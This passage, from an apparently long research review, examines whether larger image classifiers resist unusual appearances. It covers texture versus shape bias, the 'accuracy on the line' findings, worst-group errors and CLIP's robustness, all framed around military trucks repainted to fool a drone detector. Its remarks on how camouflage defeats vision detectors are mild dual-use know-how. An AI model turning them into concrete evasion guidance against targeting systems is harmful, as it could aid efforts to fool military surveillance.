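Chance is the other influence. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial parameters and the order of the pictures. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated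 ones.

Two of the copies also gave different labels to 16 per cent of the ordinary test pictures and to 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet, the collection of everyday objects in odd positions. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements must have been between two wrong labels, because the copies' average accuracy there was only 26 per cent.

The same test on a larger network, first trained on 300 million pictures, gave higher accuracy and less disagreement. Its accuracy averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated pictures, and two copies disagreed on 25 per cent of ObjectNet. Accuracy still varied on pictures with very low contrast, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary pictures. Because this network had both more parameters and more training data, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

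### Texture against shape

Most of the evidence about which cues real classifiers use concerns texture, the fine repeating pattern of a surface such as fur or brick. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a classifier can do with small details alone. They modified ResNet-50 so that it scored each patch of 33 by 33 pixels (about 2 per cent of the picture's area) separately and then averaged the scores. The resulting network, called a BagNet, has no information about where the patches were, so a picture of five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

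The BagNet's five highest-scoring labels still included the correct one for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with about 93 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Because the BagNet scores every patch, the researchers could see which details it used. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. It also tended to mistake typewriter keys for a handheld computer.

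Small patches are therefore enough to classify most ImageNet pictures, but ordinary networks may also use larger structures. Brendel and Bethge tested this by scrambling pictures in a way that kept local details but destroyed the overall shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. In another test, deeper and more accurate networks combined information across longer distances than VGG-16 did.

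The best-known experiment on the subject sets the two cues against each other. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network, the filter-based kind that includes ResNet-50.) They combined photographs of objects with pictures of textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category, with no instruction to prefer shape or texture. The results count only answers that matched one of the two cues:

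| Who or what classified the images | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 labelled an image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. Further tests found the same bias toward texture in SqueezeNet, a very compact network, and in ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers as ResNet-50, so greater size within this range did not remove the bias.

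Changing the training pictures made ResNet-50 rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the network on the result. Its share of shape answers rose from 22 to 81 per cent. Like varying the paint in the two-cue example, this also lowered accuracy, from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

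### The challenge to the texture account

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the experiment's design. The "texture" in the combined images also included colours and pieces of contour. This texture also covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more evidence for the texture label than for the shape label. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

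Their alternative is to suppress one kind of feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut pictures into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape, such as the contour of a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified the same 800 pictures in 16 categories. The figures below give the accuracy with each feature suppressed as a share of the accuracy on the original pictures:

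| Who or what classified the pictures | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 (5.4 million parameters) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Better training more than doubled ResNet-50's score with local shape disrupted, without adding parameters. MobileNetV3, the only lightweight classifier in the group, had the lowest score in every column of the results. But an EfficientNet with 30 million parameters, more than ResNet-50 has, kept only 24 per cent with local shape disrupted, so parameter count alone does not explain the ranking.

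The table's comparison of shape and texture is less even than it appears. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter removed about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle removed more than four-fifths of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. In a control test with an eight-by-eight grid, drawing only these edges onto unshuffled pictures cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54 per cent. Shuffling cut it to 7 per cent, so the edges explain only part of the drop.

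Removing a cue is also different from making it misleading. In the two-cue example, a model that gets no information from the paint relies on the outline alone, which gives odds of 9 to 1 for "truck", or a probability of 0.90. When the paint is misleading, the same model's probability for "truck" is 0.155. A network can therefore keep 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and still follow texture when it conflicts with shape, so both sets of results could be right.

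Dazzle paint on a truck both removes the familiar green and adds strong false edges, which may or may not point to another label. For an ImageNet classifier, the edges might point to "zebra", because that is one of its labels and Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling did unusually little harm to the recognition of zebras. A detector with only vehicle labels has no zebra label, so it is more likely to give every label a low score.

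*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds further problems with the combined images. When convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels instead of the 16 categories, they identified the shape in only 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. People also had trouble, and agreed much less with one another about the textures than about the shapes. The share of shape answers also doesn't show how often a network recognises anything, because a network that gets 8 per cent right on shape and 2 per cent on texture has the same share as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent.

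A rise in the share of shape answers may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at texture. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it labels both correctly. BagNets scored close to chance, as expected. Training on repainted pictures, which had sharply raised the share of shape answers, hardly improved this score. Two vision transformers had the same design and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained on labelled pictures scored 24 per cent and the one trained on pictures paired with text scored 78 per cent. Training therefore made a large difference that was not reflected in their ImageNet accuracy.

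The older account is partly right. ImageNet's labels can largely be predicted from small details, and networks with basic training depend on such details far more than people do, whether the details are called texture or local shape. But convolutional networks do not have a fixed preference for texture, because both the images and the training recipe can change what they use.

The preference also varies with the subject of the images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite pictures, it depended more on texture and colour, and less on local shape, than when they trained it on ordinary photographs. The aerial and satellite collections show scenes such as fields and residential areas, for which surface pattern is a sensible cue, so they are poor evidence about a vehicle detector. In some cases, pretraining on ImageNet cut the accuracy lost from removing texture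 or colour by up to 20 per cent.

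## What a larger model gains when the training images stay the same

In the strictest version of the argument about the striped trucks, the small and large models learn from the same images and differ only in size. Researchers can test this version because hundreds of networks, from phone classifiers to much larger ones, have learned from the same ImageNet photographs. The tests have to measure both how often the larger models fail and whether they fail on the same pictures as the smaller ones.

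### Fewer failures, as the line predicts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Some conditions used new photographs from datasets such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, and others used ordinary test images with added fog, blur or noise. Seventy-eight of the networks were trained only on the standard ImageNet training images, with no special measures to make them robust.

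The researchers plotted accuracy on new photographs against accuracy on ordinary test pictures for these 78 networks. They stretched both axes so that a rise from 98 to 99 per cent covers more distance than a rise from 50 to 51. Networks that did better on the ordinary pictures also did better on the new ones, and the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for practically all the variation in the networks' accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and for 95 per cent of it on ObjectNet.

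Effective robustness is a network's distance above or below this line:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed pictures − accuracy that the line predicts

Suppose the line predicts 68 per cent accuracy on changed pictures for a network with 80 per cent ordinary accuracy, and 80 per cent for a network with 90 per cent. Network A scores 80 per cent on ordinary pictures and 75 on changed ones, so its effective robustness is +7 points. Network B scores 90 and 76, so its effective robustness is −4 points. Network B still labels slightly more of the changed pictures correctly, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants the fewest failures. Effective robustness indicates whether something besides ordinary accuracy helps a network with changed pictures.

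The table below gives figures for nine of the standard networks. The corrupted images cover 38 kinds of damage, most of them at five strengths, and the last column is for ImageNet-V2.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 34.0% | −0.1 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 31.3% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 35.0% | +0.5 |
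| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 40.5% | +0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 46.1% | 0.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 47.8% | +0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.5% | 43.8% | −0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1% | 60.3% | +0.2 |

The five ResNets share a basic design, and the largest has about five times as many parameters as the smallest. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, the error rate on corrupted pictures falls from 65 to 52 per cent, so size does affect the failure rate on these pictures. Effective robustness stays within a point of zero and shows no trend, which means the larger networks fail about as often as you would expect from their ordinary accuracy.

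More parameters alone do not bring even that gain. VGG-16 has roughly forty times as many parameters as the phone network MobileNetV2 but scores slightly lower on both kinds of image. EfficientNet-B5 gains much more over the smaller B0, but it also takes higher-resolution images, so the two models differ in more than parameters. B5 still mislabels about 40 per cent of the corrupted images.

Training on more images of the same kind has a similar effect to using a larger model. Taori and colleagues trained networks on between one half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's training images. The networks trained on fewer images were less accurate, but their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was no lower.

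*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models, including some methods much older than neural networks. Changing a model's size, length of training or number of training pictures moved it along the line rather than off it. Models fell nearly as close to the line for satellite pictures from later years as for ImageNet-V2. They were much more scattered for wildlife cameras at new locations, where the line accounted for only 54 per cent of the variation among networks trained from scratch.

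One of their tests comes close to repainting. Networks were trained on computer-rendered pictures of objects, then tested on pictures with altered textures and lighting. The line accounted for 97.5 per cent of the variation among 39 models. However, these networks had to estimate how an object was turned, and colour is little help with that. Colour is much more useful for separating green trucks from white vans, so a classifier that does this is more likely to depend on it.

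A narrow image library can also limit what a larger model gains. Along the line, size helps by raising ordinary accuracy, but if a small classifier already labels every held-out picture of green trucks and white vans correctly, a larger one can't score higher. Both would sit at the same point on the horizontal axis, so the line would give no reason to expect the larger model to do better on striped trucks.

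### When ordinary accuracy stops predicting

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why the line appears. Each picture is a list of d numbers and has one of two labels. Pictures with the same label scatter around an average picture, in a bell curve with equal spread in every direction. Under the new conditions, the difference between the two averages is multiplied by α and the spread by γ, and a displacement in a random direction moves the averages as well. For any classifier that adds up weighted inputs, the two accuracies then obey an approximate rule:

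Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For a classifier with 90 per cent ordinary accuracy, that number is 1.28. If α/γ is 0.7, multiplying the two gives 0.90, so accuracy would fall to 82 per cent. A classifier with 98 per cent ordinary accuracy would fall to 92 per cent. The rule works because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction that affects the classifier's score, so the displacement hardly changes the score. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

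The proof requires the displacement to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the displacement, the relationship can be far from linear. Russian crews painting their trucks probably don't know a Ukrainian detector's parameters, but they may not need to. If most detectors have learned that army trucks are green, covering the green moves the image along a direction those detectors use, so the displacement is not independent of them.

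The prediction failed badly on a medical data set in which colour was part of what changed. Networks learned to recognise tumours in small pictures of tissue from several hospitals, and Miller and colleagues tested them on tissue from another hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently. Networks with 95 per cent accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. The wide variation remained after the researchers averaged each network over ten training runs, so random seeds alone do not explain it.

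How well the line fits also depends on the type of image damage. It accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation with plain random noise on small photographs, but 93 per cent with noise that had the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse on changed pictures. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when noisy training data is combined with irrelevant features. Shortcuts can have the same effect, because they tend to crowd out the more complex features that identify the object. A larger model that raised its library score by fitting noise in its training data could therefore be a worse choice for the striped trucks than a small one.

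### Pictures that contradict the usual cue

The line describes averages over thousands of varied pictures, whereas in a picture of a repainted truck, a normally reliable cue is misleading. Researchers study this situation by grouping the images in a data set by both label and cue. The widely used Waterbirds data set contains bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. The waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water break the pattern. The worst-group error is the highest error rate among the four groups.

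Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied model size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the training pictures were men. Under ordinary training, average error fell as models grew, to as low as 4.2 per cent on Waterbirds and 4.6 per cent on CelebA. Error on the worst group, made up of pictures that broke the usual pattern, such as blond men in CelebA, stayed near 44 per cent on Waterbirds and above 50 per cent on CelebA at every size.

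Larger models fell even further behind small ones when the researchers gave rare groups extra weight in the loss, so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the worst-group error rose from 25.6 per cent for the narrowest network to above 60 per cent for networks large enough to fit every training picture. On Waterbirds, it rose from 26.6 per cent for a small model to at least 42.4 per cent for the large ones.

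The researchers attribute this to memorisation. A large network can fit an exception by storing details unique to that picture, and training tends to favour the solution with the fewest exceptions to memorise. In the library of 10,000 pictures, paint gives the wrong answer for 2 per cent and outline for 10 per cent, so a network that follows paint has 200 exceptions to memorise and one that follows outline has 1,000. Once a large network has memorised the 200, giving them extra weight no longer matters. A small network cannot memorise that many, so the extra weight pushes it towards a cue that works in every group.

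Sagawa and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified setting, where at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples follow the misleading cue and that cue is much less noisy than the true one. A large enough model then gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, even with the extra weight. A small model trained with extra weight can get less than a quarter of that group wrong.

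The effect of model size depends on the mix of training pictures. Randomly discarding pictures until all groups were the same size left only 3.4 per cent of CelebA, but a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1 per cent. With these balanced sets, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. An army could balance its training set this way only if it already had some pictures of trucks in unusual paint.

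Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, argue that the harm from size is less general than it seems. They varied the depth and width of several families of networks, using ordinary training without extra weight for rare groups. Increasing model size did not raise error on the worst-performing group. Among pretrained networks, it sometimes helped. On Waterbirds, ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18 per cent lower than ResNet-18, but on CelebA size made no significant difference.

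Networks trained from random parameters on only the data set itself did not improve with size. This result is the closest match to the strict form of the argument, and it supports it. Larger models did better only after training on other data, which the strict form rules out.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that this advantage depends on how the training balances the labels. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. When the labels were suitably balanced, larger models did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among those that fitted every training example. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger models did no better or did worse. Showing the rarer label more often was one of the methods that could fail, probably because the network repeatedly saw the same few exceptions and memorised them.

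These experiments are easier than the striped-truck case in one respect, because Waterbirds contains some waterbirds on land, which penalise a rule based on background during training. A library with no repainted trucks has no examples that penalise the misleading cue, so a model of any size may do best on the library by keeping that cue, as in the two-cue example. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that this can happen for a class of statistical models.

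### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

The best theoretical reason to expect a larger model to help is a theorem about smoothness. A classifier is smooth if a small change in the image can cause only a small change in the score. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. If the constant is low, a slight change to the image cannot switch the classifier from a confident "truck" to a confident "tent".

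Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered n training examples, each described by d numbers, and a model with p parameters. Their theorem applies to any model whose average squared error on the training examples is lower than the noise in the labels by at least ε. With high probability, every such model satisfies

Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

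where σ² is the amount of label noise. "Roughly" covers constant and logarithmic factors. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of 100 numbers each, and leave out the factor ε/σ. A model with 1,000 parameters can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 10. With 100,000 parameters the minimum falls to about 1. Plain fitting takes about n parameters, while smooth fitting takes about n times d.

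The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly as its parameters change, and no parameter is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. It means that a smooth function of many numbers is nearly always close to its average value. Bell-curve data in many dimensions have this property.
- The labels contain some noise, so that the inputs do not fully determine them.

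The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. A smooth function stays close to its average, so it can rarely be near +1 on half the examples and near −1 on the other half. The chance that one function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that at least one of N such functions fits them is at most N times that. A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of e^p functions, so a fit becomes likely only when p reaches about nd/L². Solving for L gives the square root in the theorem.

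*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) recovers the original theorem and extends it to four more settings. These include models with several outputs, such as classifiers with many labels, and data in which each example depends on the one before.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a good robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, thousands of times more than a phone classifier has. They call their comparisons with real data highly speculative, because nobody knows how many dimensions photographs effectively have. They also cite experiments on handwritten digits with networks trained to resist optimised patterns. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. Their theorem suggests a threshold of 1 to 10 million parameters, which is too high but much closer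 than the estimate of about 10,000 based on fitting the training data alone.

If the theorem describes real photographs even approximately, small networks face a limit that large ones do not. The strict form of the argument does not account for this difference. But the theorem gives a minimum, so it rules out only a small model that fits the noise smoothly. It does not guarantee that training will make a large model smooth. A small model can also avoid the limit if its developers stop training before it begins to fit the noise.

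Smoothness is also a weak defence against repainting, because new paint changes a picture a great deal. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture with values between 0 and 1, the size of a change can be measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in those values. The faint overlay that van Lier and colleagues computed, which changes each value by at most 8 steps out of 255, would move such a picture by at most about 12. New paint that covers a quarter of the picture and changes each colour value there by 0.5 moves it by about 97. A network smooth enough to keep its label under the overlay could still change it under the new paint.

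### What compression can change

Developers often make a lightweight classifier by shrinking a large one. One method is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Bubeck and Sellke prove that their limit still applies to the distilled network. Its minimum Lipschitz constant depends on its own number of parameters, and the large network's size can improve the trade-off only by a logarithmic factor.

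Another method is pruning, which deletes some of a network's parameters. A pruned network can have the same overall accuracy as the original but label particular pictures differently. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) introduces a way to find those pictures. The researchers train a population of full networks and a population of pruned ones, then compare the most common label each population gives to every picture. If the two labels differ, the picture is a "pruning identified exemplar".

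Suppose seven of ten full networks label a photograph "truck" and three label it "bus", while four of ten pruned networks choose "truck" and six choose "bus". The photograph counts because the most common label has changed, which would not be the case if six pruned networks had still chosen "truck". Comparing populations is important because even networks that differ only in their random seed disagree on some pictures, so a difference between one full network and one pruned network could be due to chance rather than compression.

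The method does not require the full networks' label to be correct, so the changes in behaviour it detects may not be new errors. For a drone detector, it would be useful to run the full and pruned versions on unusual vehicles and see whether the pruned version misses trucks that the full version finds. An unchanged average accuracy would not rule this out, because unusual vehicles make up so little of the test set.

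### Whether the failures fall on the same images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure error consistency with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between two raters. If the models' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong about an image, even if their wrong labels differ. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

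Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 pictures. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 90 pictures, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Both are then right on 75 pictures and wrong on 15, and each model is wrong on 5 that the other gets right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 4. A user who adds the second model as a check could therefore catch at most 5 of the first model's 20 errors.

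Kappa can be misleading when one model is much more accurate than the other. In the earlier example, the small model misses 40 of 100 striped trucks and the large one misses 10, all of them among the 40. The models agree on 70 pictures, and chance agreement is 0.58, so kappa is only 0.29, the highest value possible with these two accuracies. A low kappa between a small and a large model therefore does not show that they fail on different pictures. Researchers should also report what share of the large model's errors the small model also makes.

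Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks of different designs, all trained on ImageNet, with one another and with people. The tests used line drawings, black silhouettes and objects with swapped textures. The objects with swapped textures, such as the cat with elephant skin, are the closest of the three to a repainted vehicle. On all three tests, the networks' errors overlapped with one another more than people's errors did, whatever the networks' design. A network with feedback loops, built to resemble the primate visual system, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

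The high overlap between the networks' errors probably reflects something shared in how they classify, rather than some pictures being hard for any viewer. On the line drawings and the swapped textures, the overlap between networks and people was close to zero, meaning the pictures the networks got wrong were not especially the ones people got wrong. This is good evidence for the argument, though it comes from networks of one general type trained on one collection of images.

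These shared errors are compatible with the frequent disagreements that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of ResNet-50. If one copy labels a kettle "vase" and the other labels it "lamp", they disagree about the label, but kappa counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Such a disagreement can't supply the right label, but it can alert a person to look at the picture.

Another test uses ImageNet-Adversarial, a set of difficult natural photographs that includes only those a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance (0.5 per cent) on this set. Among networks with higher ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with a gain of at least 8 points on the difficult set.

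This result is evidence against the claim that a better model must keep failing where ResNet-50 fails. The researchers attribute most of the sudden bend to how the photographs were chosen, and some of the better networks had more training data as well as more parameters. Even so, one classifier's failures are a poor guide to what will defeat a stronger one. Likewise, a paint scheme tested against only one small detector may not work against a stronger detector.

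Language models offer a parallel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If errors were random, they would agree a third of the time on questions with four options. Agreement was substantially higher among more accurate models and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. Better models may therefore converge on the same mistakes even as they make fewer of them. Part of the effect could have a simpler cause, because some wrong answers are closer to correct and accurate models may be especially likely to choose them.

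Differences in training seem more likely to produce different errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) describes training a simple classifier on the combined features of two image models. The combination did better than either model alone, which suggests that neither model's features included everything useful in the other's. The gain was larger for models trained on different data than for models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The best combination was ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text.

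## What broader training adds and what retraining on a narrow image set removes

In practice, a large model will have learned from enormous collections of web images before a military user adapts it to a targeting library. CLIP, whose features combined best with ResNet-50's, is a well-studied example of what those images add and how much of that later, narrower training can remove.

### How CLIP learns from captions

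Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, searching for text that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a text into a list of the same length.

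Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs. The program compares every picture in the batch with every text by computing a similarity, the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers. With only three pairs, there would be nine similarities, and training would raise the three for real pairs and lower the other six. The loss is the same as an ordinary classifier's, except that the possible "labels" for a picture are all the texts in its batch. The program also matches each text against all the pictures and averages the two losses.

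To classify pictures with CLIP, a user writes a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a truck", and CLIP picks the label whose phrase is most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories. The best CLIP model scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures.

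Training on web captions should also weaken the link between paint colour and label. The word "truck" presumably appears beside red, white, rusty and toy trucks, so colour predicts it poorly. In the two-cue example, outline predicted the label better than colour when the image library included varied paint, and web pictures may already contain that variety.

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven collections of new photographs and other pictures that differ from ImageNet's. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ordinary test pictures. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap in accuracy between the two by up to 75 per cent. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists the best model's scores as 88.9 per cent on renditions such as paintings and sculptures, 60.2 on sketches, 70.0 on ObjectNet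 and 77.2 on ImageNet-Adversarial.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, except on natural shifts like these, CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models. A striped truck filmed by a drone is a natural shift, the kind of change CLIP handles well.

### Tracing the gain to the pictures

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways. Radford and colleagues had already found that the design and size of their CLIP models did not affect effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what accuracy on ordinary images predicts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five other possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the captions, the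 text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

Tests by Taori, Miller and their colleagues had ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation for CLIP's robustness. To isolate the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The two models had similar effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained model with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

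They then did the opposite, keeping varied pictures and removing nearly all the language. They trained an encoder on 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then gave a picture an ImageNet label if its caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, which was true of only 11 per cent of the pictures. The resulting classifier scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the changed pictures. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million pictures and their captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent, so the two had similar effective robustness.

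Varying the test phrases in more than a hundred ways did not explain the effect either, nor did training on ImageNet with similar losses that compare pairs. The remaining explanation is the kind of pictures used in training. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers collect varied pictures without having to label them consistently.

Larger models often have broader training, which provides most of the effective robustness. A small model could also gain robustness from broader training. However, the models in the controlled experiments were much less accurate than OpenAI's, so applying the result to the strongest models is an extrapolation.

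### A very large model that prefers shape

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that its largest model gave the shape answer 87 per cent of the time on the images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The figure was 96 per cent for people and 20 to 30 per cent for most earlier networks.

This vision transformer was trained on about 4 billion images and has 22 billion parameters, so the figure can't be credited to size alone. One comparison in the paper isolates the effect of size, but on a different task, estimating distances in street scenes. With the same training data and a simple readout, a 4-billion-parameter version got 33 per cent of its estimates within 10 per cent of the true distance, and the 22-billion-parameter version got 41 per cent. So greater size can improve results when the training data are already broad.

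The training source also affects shape preference in models of the same size. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared CLIP models with models trained on labels, using a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The CLIP models' preference for shape was 7 per cent higher for one design and 12 per cent higher for the other. These differences are much smaller than the gap between the 22-billion-parameter model and older networks.

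### Whether the web already contains the test

CLIP's scores on sketches and paintings may not show how well it handles an unfamiliar appearance. Both are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from, so they are probably familiar to CLIP even though they are new to a network trained on ImageNet photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a narrow version of this objection. From about 200 million captioned web pictures in the public LAION collection, they removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training picture did. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8 per cent on sketches, down from 50.2. An ImageNet-trained network with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14 per cent, so near-copies explain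 little of CLIP's advantage.

But removing near-copies leaves many other renditions, such as sketches and paintings, in place. If the test contains a drawing of a particular dog, the training set may still contain drawings of cats and other dogs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 11 million renditions remained in the earlier study's filtered collection. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained programs to tell photographs from renditions, and extracted 57 million LAION pictures that were almost certainly photographs.

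A CLIP model trained only on these photographs scored 17.8 per cent on renditions, while one trained on a random LAION sample of the same size scored 39.6 per cent. On photographs, the photographs-only model scored slightly higher, at 39.7 per cent against 37.0. Replacing 13 million of its training photographs with renditions raised its rendition score to 40.8 per cent. The relative loss on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, which suggests that adding more pictures of the same kind would not remove it.

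The 2024 study supports the sceptic, because much of CLIP's success on renditions depends on having renditions in its training data. It also supports part of the argument about larger models, since a type of appearance missing from the training data remains difficult even with tens of millions of other pictures. In practice, though, an army would not care whether a model recognised striped trucks through "true" generalisation or because its training data included painted buses and zebras. If the training data included web pictures collected after May 2026, it might even contain photographs of the trucks themselves.

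Two other results from the study are more encouraging. Models that began with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score, so a few examples of an unusual style can help a lot when the rest of the training is broad. On difficult photographs, including ObjectNet's, the photographs-only model had the same effective robustness as a model trained on the full mixture. A photograph of a striped truck is closer to these photographs than to a drawing, although neither test isolates the effect of paint.

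### Distortions meant to be new to everyone

To avoid the problem of familiar pictures, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied six of them to ImageNet test pictures at five strengths:

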